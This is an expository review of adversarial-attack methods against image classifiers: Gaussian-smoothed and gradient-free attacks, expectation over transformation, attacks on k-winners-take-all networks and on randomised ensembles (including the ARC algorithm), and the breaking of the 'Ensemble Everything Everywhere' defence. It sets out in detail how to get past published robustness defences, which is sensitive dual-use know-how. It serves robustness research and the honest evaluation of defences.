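When no smooth replacement is available, the attacker can smooth the loss itself. Let u be random noise with independent entries drawn from a standard bell curve, and let σ set its size. The Gaussian-smoothed loss is the average loss over noisy copies of the input:

L_σ(x) = E[ L(x + σu) ]

Its gradient has two forms:

- the average of gradients: ∇L_σ(x) = E[ ∇L(x + σu) ]
- the average of loss values, weighted by the noise: ∇L_σ(x) = (1/σ) · E[ L(x + σu) · u ]

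The second form comes from writing the average as the integral of L times a bell curve centred on x. Only the bell curve depends on x, so we can differentiate it instead of L. The first form differentiates L, which is valid only if L has no jumps.

A step function shows the difference. Let the input be a single number x, and let the loss be 0 when x is below 1, where the classifier is right, and 1 otherwise. The attacker starts at x = 0 with σ = 1. The smoothed loss there has a slope of 0.24, so the attacker should increase x. Four invented draws give:

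| Noise u | Loss at x + u | Gradient of the loss | Loss × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |

The step is flat on both sides of the jump, so the average of gradients is zero even after a million draws. The weighted average points the right way. A vote count is also flat between jumps, so only the weighted average works for an ensemble that votes.

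The choice of σ matters a great deal. With σ = 1, about 16% of draws cross the step. With σ = 0.25, only about one in 32,000 does, and the attacker will probably see nothing but zeros. Too much smoothing is also a problem, as the earlier ensemble that picks one of two members at random shows. There the usual loss led to (−0.71, −0.71), although (−1, 0) would have fooled one member. The attacker could instead smooth the ensemble's error rate:

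| Smoothing | Error rate at (−0.71, −0.71) | Error rate at (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| σ = 0.3 | 26% | 32% |
| σ = 1 | 42% | 36% |

Moderate smoothing gives the attacker a slope to follow and keeps the successful perturbation on top. Heavy smoothing brings back the original mistake. (Averaging a classifier's votes over noise is also the basis of randomised smoothing, a certified defence.)

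### Attacks that need no gradient

The weighted average uses only loss values, so it also works for attackers who can't compute gradients at all. The method that Uesato and colleagues adapted, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), is a close relative. It draws a vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1 and computes

( L(x + cv) − L(x − cv) ) / (2c) · v

for a small but finite c. It averages this over n draws and takes a step. Because it compares two points some distance apart, it can detect a change that the gradient at x misses. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a network that rounds its logits very finely. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but finite differences still work.

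These comparisons take many queries, because each one measures the slope in only one direction and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. If the loss is linear, 100 draws give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.18 to the true gradient, and 10,000 draws give 0.87. Each draw takes two queries, so an attack of 100 steps needs 20,000 queries per image with 100 draws per step, and 2 million with 10,000. A single backward pass through a differentiable network gives all 3,072 slopes, so averaging gradients takes far less computation where it works.

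Uesato and colleagues retested published defences with both gradient-free and conventional gradient-based attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the accuracy of PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence that had resisted two-way replacement, fell from 75% to below 10%. An adversarially trained network stayed at about 47%, which suggests that gradient-based attacks had not greatly overestimated its robustness.

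Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It changes a random square patch of the image by the full perturbation budget and keeps the change if the loss improves. Each trial uses one query, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image.

Decision-based attacks need only the final label. They typically start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Binary search can locate the boundary on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length in ten queries, but choosing the line takes many more because each query returns so little information. Tramèr and colleagues say these attacks can match gradient-based ones if they run until they stop improving.

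Randomness can defeat these methods, because a defence whose output varies between identical queries can mislead a binary search. Mahmood and colleagues left query-only attacks out of their tests because even slight random noise can defeat them. A substitute model may also need fewer queries overall, because an outside attacker makes most of them before the attack and reuses the results for every image. Training the four substitutes for thermometer encoding took 320,000 queries, fewer than SPSA would need for a single image at 10,000 draws per step.

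### A network built to be discontinuous

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than to remove them. They replaced the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. When k is 2 and a layer produces 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, the next layer receives 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.02, the next layer receives 3.00, 0, 2.02 and 0 instead. Different weights now apply, so the network's output jumps.

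Each jump can trigger others in later layers. Xiao and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random starting weights is very likely to change its set of winners when the input's direction changes even slightly. Training still works because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image does. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation that would make BPDA possible, and argued that the errors of any such approximation would quickly build up from layer to layer.

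They reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. Both networks kept only the largest 10% of each layer's outputs. Their black-box test used adversarial examples from an independently trained copy. Under Tramèr and colleagues' rule of thumb, such examples could not have refuted the 50.0% figure.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the margin along a random direction, it jumped repeatedly even though the input changed by at most 0.1%. Each gradient reflected only the tiny plateau around the point where it was computed.

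The final attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or 2 million evaluations per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255 per colour value, so a typical noise vector was about as long as the largest permitted perturbation. The averages therefore reflected the trend across the whole permitted range instead of one plateau. Robust accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the first network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the second.

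It is not entirely clear which form of the smoothed gradient they used. They describe a black-box attack based on finite differences, but their formula averages gradients. Averaging gradients ignores the jumps, so it would work only if the slopes between jumps also follow the overall trend. The result is valid either way, because an adversarial example still fools the model however the attacker found it.

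The second network ended up far less robust than adversarially trained networks usually are. If jagged gradients defeat the attack used in training, the training never includes the examples that a better attack would find. Mahmood and colleagues' substitute models also got round the discontinuities, showing that k-winners-take-all networks without adversarial training were about as vulnerable as undefended ones.

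### Averaging over altered copies

An attacker can also average over small changes to the model instead of the image. *MUTEN* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) makes several copies of the target model and alters 1–4% of the weights or neurons in each layer, for example by adding noise to some weights, shuffling others or disconnecting a neuron. A selection procedure favours copies that differ from one another. The attack then follows the average gradient of the original and its copies.

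An ensemble helps the attacker here because the altered copies keep most of the original model's behaviour. Their gradients should share a component that points towards the original's adversarial examples, and their individual errors should partly cancel when the gradients are combined. The copies need no training, but an attack with five of them takes about six times as much computation as an attack on the original alone.

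On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, PGD's success rate rose by 32 percentage points with one copy and 43 with ten. The success rate of the C&W attack, which searches for small perturbations under ℓ2, fell by 9 points with one copy and rose by 21 with ten. At small budgets, the copies often made no difference or reduced the success rate.

These gains are weak evidence about deliberate defences because all the networks were undefended. A gain of 43 points means plain PGD succeeded at most 57% of the time, whereas a well-tuned PGD attack fools an undefended CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image with perturbations of this size. Saturated probabilities may explain the poor baseline, in which case rescaling the logits might have worked as well without extra computation. The method also averages gradients, so it cannot help if every copy ends in the same hard vote.

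### Averaging over the defence's own randomness

Some defences supply the noise themselves, by resizing each image at random or switching off random neurons. The gradient from one run may then be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over the defence's random choices r:

∇ₓ E[ L(f_r(x), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f_rᵢ(x), y)

EOT uses the first form of the smoothed gradient with a different source of noise. In Gaussian smoothing, the attacker chooses σ and accepts some distortion of the loss. In EOT, the defence determines the noise distribution, so the average is the expected loss the attacker faces. If the defence also contains jumps, the attacker can use BPDA within each draw.

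Computation grows in proportion to n, the number of draws averaged, while the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose the random part of a single gradient is three times as long as the true average gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the true direction is then about 0.32 with one draw, 0.73 with ten and 0.96 with 100. Going from ten draws to 100 takes ten times as much extra computation as going from one to ten, and may not be worth it, since errors also partly cancel over successive steps.

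Athalye and colleagues defeated stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random neurons, by averaging gradients over just ten random draws and fixing a numerical instability. Its robust accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to zero at ε = 0.031. The defence's designers had tested it with a single gradient step.

An attack on a randomised defence should draw new random transformations at each step. A random-resizing defence for ImageNet kept 32.8% accuracy when its designers attacked it using a fixed set of resizing patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. When they sampled from the full distribution instead, accuracy fell to zero at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten trials.

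Taking more samples cannot make up for a badly chosen loss. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector that flags images whose class scores react unusually to noise. Its designers had tried PGD with EOT, but PGD produced abnormally confident predictions, which the detector flagged. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the image's logits to those of an ordinary image from another class, applying EOT to that objective, and the detector flagged none of the resulting images. The two-member ensemble has the same problem, since even an exact average of the cross-entropy gradients leads the attack to the wrong place.

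## Does picking a member at random protect the ensemble?

An ensemble that draws one member at random for each image runs only that member, so it needs no more computation per image than a single network. The attacker has to choose a perturbation before the draw, and a perturbation that fools one member may not fool another. The protection depends on how often one perturbation can fool several members. The usual attack on such ensembles often misses such perturbations, so early tests greatly overstated the protection.

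### The game

The defender draws member m with probability qₘ, afresh for each image and without looking at the image. The attacker knows the members and the probabilities, but not the result of the draw. The ensemble's robust accuracy is therefore

A(q) = average over images of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σₘ qₘ · 1{member m is right at x + δ} ]

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives a small example in which picking a member at random helps. The inputs are points on a line. Half are at 0 and belong to class A, while a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these belong to class B. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One member classifies points to the left of −½ as B, the other classifies points to the right of +½ as B, and each classifies all other points as A.

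Under attack, either member alone misclassifies every input. The first member already misclassifies the inputs at +1, and the attacker makes it misclassify the rest by moving those at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the member, the attacker must move each input at 0 either left or right, and either move fools only one member, so the error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

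In this example, choosing between the two members by coin toss gives a lower error rate under attack than using either one alone, but not lower than always answering A, which has an error rate of only 50%.

Meunier and colleagues also prove that, when both sides may randomise, the lowest error rate a defender can guarantee with a random mixture equals the highest an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. This result does not show how much the best mixture improves on the best single classifier. When the classes are far enough apart, some single classifier is optimal.

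Randomising is useful to an attacker who doesn't know the probability of each member being picked, but not to one who does, because for each image some single perturbation does at least as much damage as any random choice. Perdomo and Singer build an attack for the first case in rounds. They start with equal probabilities, find the best perturbation against that mixture, lower the probabilities of the members it fools, and repeat. The attacker then picks at random from all the perturbations found. Against their five classifiers of digits, the best single perturbation reduced the most accurate member's accuracy to 30%, and 30 rounds of this procedure reduced it to 16.8%.

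Robust accuracy also assumes that the attacker submits each image only once. If an image fools the ensemble half the time, an attacker who submits it five times has a 97% chance of at least one success.

### When a random draw helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when drawing between two members is worthwhile. Each image falls into one of five cases:

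- The attacker can fool neither member.
- The attacker can fool only the first.
- The attacker can fool only the second.
- A single perturbation fools both.
- The attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same perturbation.

The draw gains something over both members only in the last case. Let s be the share of images in that case, and let e₁ and e₂ be the two members' error rates under attack. A random draw beats the better member if and only if

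s > |e₁ − e₂|

The best probabilities are then ½ and ½, which give an error rate of (e₁ + e₂ − s)/2. Otherwise the defender should always use the better member. An uneven mixture such as 90% and 10% can at best match the better of these two options.

Suppose the attacker can fool each of two members on the same 50% of images. If no perturbation fools both, picking one at random halves the error rate to 25%, the largest reduction possible with two equally robust members. If 40% of images have a perturbation that fools both, s is only 10% and the error rate is 45%. The second case is more realistic, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

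With any number of members, simple bounds on the mixture's robust accuracy help to check published results. Let Aₘ be member m's own robust accuracy. One perturbation can't do more damage than a separate best perturbation for each member would, so A(q) cannot be lower than the weighted average of the Aₘ. The attacker can also ignore every member except the first, which gives an upper limit:

Σₘ qₘAₘ ≤ A(q) ≤ q₁A₁ + (1 − q₁)

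### Boosted adversarial training

The best-known training method for random mixtures comes from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of it and a second classifier does better under attack. The second classifier is the best possible response to the optimal attack on the first.

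However, the attacker in this theorem incurs a penalty. In one version, the penalty is a fixed amount λ, between 0 and 1, for every image altered. The defender must use the first classifier with a probability greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only the second classifier then succeeds with a probability below λ, so its expected gain is smaller than the penalty. Attacks on the first classifier remain worthwhile, but they no longer succeed every time.

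This guarantee depends on the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the defender must use the first classifier more than 90% of the time, and as λ approaches zero, the second classifier's share must also approach zero. Standard robustness tests don't penalize the attacker for altering an image, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Their training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT), follows the same plan:

1. Train the first network by adversarial training.
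2. Use PGD to make adversarial examples against it.
3. Train the second network in the ordinary way on those examples.
4. Try a range of probabilities and keep the best.

The second network learns to classify correctly where the first fails, but its training does not protect it from attacks aimed at itself. Pinot and colleagues used it for 20% of images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞, they reported 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Under the C&W attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.8, the figures were 53% and 35%. They attacked the expected loss and computed the expectation exactly, so their test had a weakness other than the sampling noise that expectation over transformation (EOT) has to average out.

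These accuracies exceed the upper limit above if the first network in the mixture is as robust as the reported single network. An attacker who ignores the second network would then leave the mixture with an accuracy of at most 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6%, even if the second network is right on every image, but the reported accuracy is 55%. For the C&W attack, the limit is 48% and the reported accuracy is 53%. The attacks on the mixture were therefore weaker than an attack on the first network alone.

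The rule for two members also suggests that BAT was unlikely to work. The second network's robust accuracy is essentially zero, so e₂ is 100%, and for BAT to help, s must exceed the first network's robust accuracy of 42%. The attacker can fool the first network on only 58% of images, so on nearly three quarters of those there would have to be no perturbation that fools both networks.

### How hard is the best attack?

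Perdomo and Singer analyse whether the best perturbation against a mixture is too hard to compute, as a defender might hope. They divide the input space into regions according to the members' answers, giving up to kᴹ regions for M members and k classes. No member's answer changes within a region, so the ensemble's expected accuracy is constant there. An attacker can find the best perturbation by locating the point in each region closest to the image, discarding points outside the budget, and choosing the remaining point with the lowest expected accuracy.

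When the members are linear, the regions are convex with flat sides. Finding the closest point in a region is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. With M members and k classes, each program has M(k−1) linear constraints. One of the paper's digit experiments uses five members and three classes, which gives 243 programs per image. For any fixed number of members, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of pixels.

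If the number of members can grow, the search may become intractable. Perdomo and Singer prove NP-hardness by reducing the subset-sum problem to an attack on the ensemble. In their construction, member i depends only on pixel i, and the attacker can fool any chosen set of members with a tiny change. The error rate is the sum of those members' probabilities. Deciding whether an attack can produce an error rate of exactly B therefore means deciding whether some subset of the probabilities adds up to B, which is NP-complete.

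But an attacker wants the highest error rate rather than a particular one, and in this construction can easily reach that maximum by changing every pixel slightly. The proof therefore doesn't show that the best attack is hard to find. That conclusion is still credible, because Meunier and colleagues describe the maximisation itself as usually NP-hard, and finding a point that satisfies as many linear inequalities as possible is a classic NP-hard problem.

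This hardness does little to protect a typical ensemble, which has between two and eight members. An attacker can try to fool every possible subset of them, which takes 7 attempts for three members and 255 for eight. With neural networks, the best perturbation for each subset is hard to find exactly because the boundaries are curved, but that is also true when attacking a single network. The attacker also doesn't need the best perturbation to show that a reported robust accuracy is too high.

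When some allowed perturbation fools every member, Perdomo and Singer's reverse hinge loss avoids the search through regions. For linear members with gradients of length 1, the weighted sum of hinge losses is convex and its slope is at most 1, so PGD brings it within any chosen τ of its minimum in about (ε/τ)² steps.

A loss close to zero does not guarantee success, because members may still be right by a tiny margin. The attacker can fix this by using max(hₘ + κ, 0) as each member's loss, which aims for a margin of −κ. Once the weighted sum falls below κ times the smallest probability, every member is wrong. This works if some allowed perturbation takes all the margins to −κ or lower.

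Without a shared perturbation, attacks that use the hinge loss can be weak. On the three-class digit task, the attack built from exact best responses reduced the five members' average accuracy to 13.4%. The version that used PGD on hinge-type losses reduced it only to 34.6%, which made it slightly less effective than attacking the averaged classifier.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that PGD on the expected loss in effect attacks an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble. For linear members, this classifier weights each member's gradient by qₘλₘ, where λₘ is the probability that the member assigns to the wrong class. The classifier therefore changes as the attack proceeds.

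They call an attack consistent if it always fools at least one member when that is possible, starting from an image that all the members classify correctly. They prove that PGD on the expected loss is not consistent. Their alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), is consistent for linear members with two classes. It works as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0 and take the members in order, from the most likely to the least likely.
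2. For the current member, find the distance ζ from the original image to its boundary, and the direction g of length 1 that leads there fastest.
3. Add βg to δ and rescale the result to length ε. For the first member, this simply gives εg.
4. Keep the new perturbation if the ensemble's expected accuracy is no higher than before. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
5. Move on to the next member.

For later members within the attacker's reach (ζ < ε), the step length is

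β = ε/(ε − ζ) · r + ρ

where r is the remaining distance from the perturbed image to the member's boundary and ρ is a small positive constant. The first factor compensates for the rescaling, so that the new perturbation is certain to fool the current member. ARC therefore fools any member within reach when its turn comes, and step 4 prevents later turns from undoing the gain in expected error.

In the earlier example, the margin gradients were (1, 0) and (0, 1), both margins were 0.9 and the budget was 1. PGD stopped at (−0.71, −0.71) and fooled neither member. ARC first moves to (−1, 0), which fools the first member. For the second member, ζ and r are both 0.9, so with ρ = 0.05 the step length is 9.05, and rescaling gives (−0.11, −0.99). This fools the second member but no longer fools the first. If each member is equally likely to be picked, the change leaves expected accuracy at 50%, so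 ARC accepts it. If the defender used the first member 60% of the time, the same change would raise expected accuracy from 40% to 60%, and ARC would reject it.

ARC is consistent but can still miss the best perturbation, as Dbouk and Shanbhag point out. Suppose both margins are 0.6 instead. Then (−0.71, −0.71) fools both members, and PGD on the expected loss finds it. One pass of ARC goes to (−1, 0) and then to (−0.54, −0.84), which fools only the second member. ARC would give an accuracy of 50%, where PGD correctly gives 0%. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and keep the lower accuracy for each image.

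The version for neural networks makes repeated passes, which may find shared perturbations that a single pass misses. In each pass, it treats every member as linear around the current image and moves toward the nearest boundary with another class. It limits the length of each move and projects the result back within the budget. Dbouk and Shanbhag used 20 passes on CIFAR-10.

Checking every rival class is slow when there are many. On CIFAR-100, checking only the four highest-scoring rivals cut the running time from 50 minutes to less than four. The measured robust accuracy of one mixture changed only from 17.32% to 17.45%.

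### How randomised ensembles fared

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT mixtures and attacked them with both methods. The results below are for ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers. The networks are ResNet-18s for ImageNet and the smaller ResNet-20s for the other datasets. The single network is also the first member of the mixture.

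| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Mixture, PGD on expected loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the mixture looked 15 points more robust than the single network under PGD, but the whole advantage disappeared under ARC. Ten random restarts did not make PGD stronger. The mixture's accuracy under attack was then 63.0%, slightly higher than the original 61.1%.

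The bounds confirm that 61.1% was far too high. The mixture used its first member about 90% of the time, so an attack on that member alone would reduce the mixture's accuracy to at most 51%. If ARC's 42.4% is close to the first member's true robust accuracy, the mixture's true robust accuracy can't be much below 38%. ARC's result for the mixture, 40.7%, is close to that lower bound, so the second member added very little protection.

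Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that these mixtures are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network, but their headline comparison uses ARC to attack the mixture (40.7%) and PGD to attack the single network (45.7%). When ARC attacks both, the gap on CIFAR-10 is less than two points, and on SVHN the mixture is three points better. In their ℓ2 results, the single network does better on all four datasets even when ARC attacks both. Overall, BAT seems to be of little use, but not clearly harmful.

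The weak attack also misled the defenders when they set the probabilities. They chose the 90% share by testing different values with PGD, but in the same search on CIFAR-10 with ARC, the best choice was to use the first network every time. Dbouk and Shanbhag note in their 2023 follow-up that a second research group had broken BAT independently.

An ensemble whose members were trained to have different weaknesses did even worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published DVERGE networks and drew each with equal probability. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC.

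Each DVERGE network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made against another. If an attacker could fool only one member at a time, picking a member at random would give an expected accuracy of 67% on an image that all three classify correctly. An accuracy of 14.9% means that, on average, more than two of the three members misclassified each attacked image, so low transfer again failed to rule out perturbations that fool several members at once.

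Picking at random among adversarially trained members improves robustness slightly, even against ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20s from different random starting weights, each with a robust accuracy of about 62% under ℓ2. Picking among all eight at random raised robust accuracy by less than three percentage points. Classifying an image took the same amount of computation as with a single network, but training took eight times as much.

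Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18s against attacks on the whole mixture and improved on ordinary adversarial training by just over one point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They tested the mixtures with adapted versions of adaptive-step PGD, not ARC, so even this small gain may be overstated.

In their follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag propose another training method, BARRE, designed using the theory for random draws. They report that it roughly matches the robustness of adversarial training and of ensembles that run every member, with a fraction of the computation. On that evidence, the main advantage of a random draw is that it takes little computation to run.

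### Random draws and query-based attacks

A random draw can make a much bigger difference to attacks that only query the model. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found an extreme case. They placed a small denoiser in front of a classifier and trained only the denoiser, using adversarial training with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass over the data. The denoiser hardly changed the image, and the combined model kept its accuracy on ordinary images. But its gradients became almost useless to an attacker, even though the whole model was differentiable.

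They then combined three such models and drew one at random for each prediction or gradient. In the version below, the classifiers behind the denoisers had already been adversarially trained at ε = 2/255. The attacks used ε = 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | One model | Random draw from three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
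| Transfer from classifiers without the denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The denoiser alone defeated the gradient attacks. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, exposed much of the weakness in the single model but failed against the random draw. It compares the losses before and after a trial change, and if those losses come from different members, the comparison partly measures the difference between the members.

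In the last and simplest attack, Boytsov and colleagues removed the denoiser, because it returned almost the same image that it received. They then attacked the classifiers directly and submitted the resulting images to the full models. Accuracy on the random ensemble fell to 18.2%. The three-point difference from the single model is within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that picking a member at random added robustness.

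AutoAttack's handling of randomness makes this mistake easy. When it detects a random model, it warns the user and suggests a version that averages gradients but leaves out Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack back, and the combined attack still failed.

Picking a member at random, without denoisers, did not stop ordinary PGD when the members were similar. PGD reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s to 2%, even though each gradient came from a single random draw. The members had the same architecture, and PGD found perturbations that worked on all of them. Square Attack left the ensemble with 76% accuracy, compared with 1% for a single network.

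Members with different architectures made those single-draw gradients less reliable. Boytsov and colleagues combined two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, all adversarially trained, and repeated the test for three training budgets:

| ε in training | Average of members under PGD | Random draw, PGD | Random draw, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
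| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Under PGD, picking a member at random seemed to make the ensemble 12 to 34 points more robust than its average member. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over many draws, brought the ensemble's score below the members' PGD average in every row. A mixture can't be less robust than its average member, so PGD must have overstated the members' robustness too.

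## What happened when "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was tested?

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses fresh randomness, an unusual combination rule and members chosen for their different weaknesses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it rivalled the best adversarially trained classifiers without any adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues then attacked it and at first overstated their success because of a bug, which Fort found. Their corrected figures are still far below what Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 11.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 47.9% and 13.8%.

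### One network as an ensemble

The defence makes four versions of the 32×32 image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and enlarges them all to the same size. It adds random noise to each, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. A single network, usually a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, classifies the whole stack at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the eye. They give the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale of 0 to 1. Both values are more than three times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

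Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer of a network, so that every layer makes a prediction. They used the layers as the members of an ensemble, which they called a self-ensemble. They found that an attack on the final layer hardly affects the predictions of most earlier layers, and that attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly fool layers in the same group.

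As with DVERGE, low transfer between members doesn't rule out an attack aimed at all of them at once.

### How CrossMax combines the layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a rule that one very confident member could not dominate, as it can when an ensemble averages logits. Their rule, CrossMax, borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It has three steps:

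1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
3. Give each class the median of its scores, or the k-th highest when the members are layers of unequal quality. The class with the highest result wins.

In this invented example, an attacker has badly fooled the third of three ensemble members. Each cell lists the scores for cat (the true class), dog and frog.

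| Member | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 3, −2 | 0, −1, −6 | 0, −1, −2 |
| 3 | 1, 12, 2 | −11, 0, −10 | −11, 0, −6 |
| Combined | average: 3.3, 5.7, 0.3 | | median: 0, −1, −2 |

Averaging the logits gives "dog", because member 3 outweighs the other two. CrossMax gives "cat".

The same table shows why CrossMax is hard to attack with gradients. A class's final score is the gap between its median and its highest score after step 1, so a class ranks higher when the members agree about it, whether or not they score it highly. If all three members had identical logits, every class would score 0.

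Suppose the attacker wants the ensemble to output "frog" and raises member 2's frog logit. When that logit reaches 0, frog's final score rises to 0 and ties with cat's, even though members 1 and 2 both still place frog 4 below cat. Raising the logit further to 2 lowers frog's score to −2, because member 2 now sets the maximum that step 2 subtracts. Gradient ascent on frog's score therefore stops at a ridge where frog only ties with cat. If the ensemble averaged logits instead, raising any member's frog logit would always raise frog's score.

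The gradient can also vanish. Members 1 and 2 both rank cat first, so cat's final score is exactly 0 and stays there under any small change to the image.

### Why the designers trusted it

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack's version for randomised models at ε = 8/255. They report robust accuracy both during the attack, after both of its stages, and when they fed the attacked images back to the network. None of these models had adversarial training.

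| Model | Unaltered images | During the attack | Attacked images fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble | 87.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 90.2% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100, one self-ensemble | 65.7% | 30.1% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 67.7% | 37.3% | 48.2% |

Their headline claims use the last column. The three combined self-ensembles came close to the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard (73.7%), and beat the best CIFAR-100 score (42.7%). Light adversarial training raised the self-ensembles' scores to 78.1% and 51.3%. Fort wrote in a LessWrong post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, that the method needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation than its rivals.

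The gap between the last two columns deserved more suspicion. Feeding the images back is a fair way to score a randomised defence, since a real attacker must choose the image before the defence draws its noise. But a gap of 16 points on CIFAR-100 means that many of AutoAttack's successes depended on a lucky draw of the noise. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has fooled the model, so it didn't try to make those images fool the model reliably.

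Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking by replacing the final selection step of CrossMax with an average in a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, or to 48.4% when they also removed step 2. They reasoned that if CrossMax had been masking gradients, accuracy would have fallen much further.

This check is weak because they attacked each variant directly and every variant kept the random noise. If the noise masked gradients, it would have inflated all the scores. The extra 9 to 19 points under CrossMax could also come from masking. Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by making adversarial examples on the averaged version and trying them on the real one.

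High and low learning rates both gave good accuracy on ordinary images, but only low ones gave high robust accuracy, which peaked early in training and then declined. Boytsov and colleagues' denoisers, which hid gradients almost completely, also came from brief training at a tiny learning rate. The similarity looks suspicious in hindsight, but it doesn't by itself prove that the ensemble's robustness came from hidden gradients.

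### What stronger attacks found

Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 test images from each dataset at ε = 8/255, strengthening the attack in stages.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a version that averages the members | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with expectation over transformation (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
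| The same, after further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack's gradient attacks are refinements of PGD and usually beat it. When plain PGD does better, as the first drop shows it did here, the defence is probably interfering with the search for adversarial examples. Running PGD for 500 steps also gives the noise in successive gradients more chance to cancel.

The third row is the clearest evidence against CrossMax. The transfer attack optimised against a different model from the one it was tested on, yet it did better than the direct attack by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial examples existed within the budget, but the gradients through CrossMax had led PGD away from them. Replacing CrossMax with an average also removes the ridge in the frog example.

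Averaging over the defence's randomness with EOT lowered accuracy by another 5 and 3 points. These drops may understate the effect of the randomness, because Zhang and colleagues added EOT second to last, after 500-step PGD had perhaps already averaged out some of the noise. They attribute the masking to both the randomness and the combination rule.

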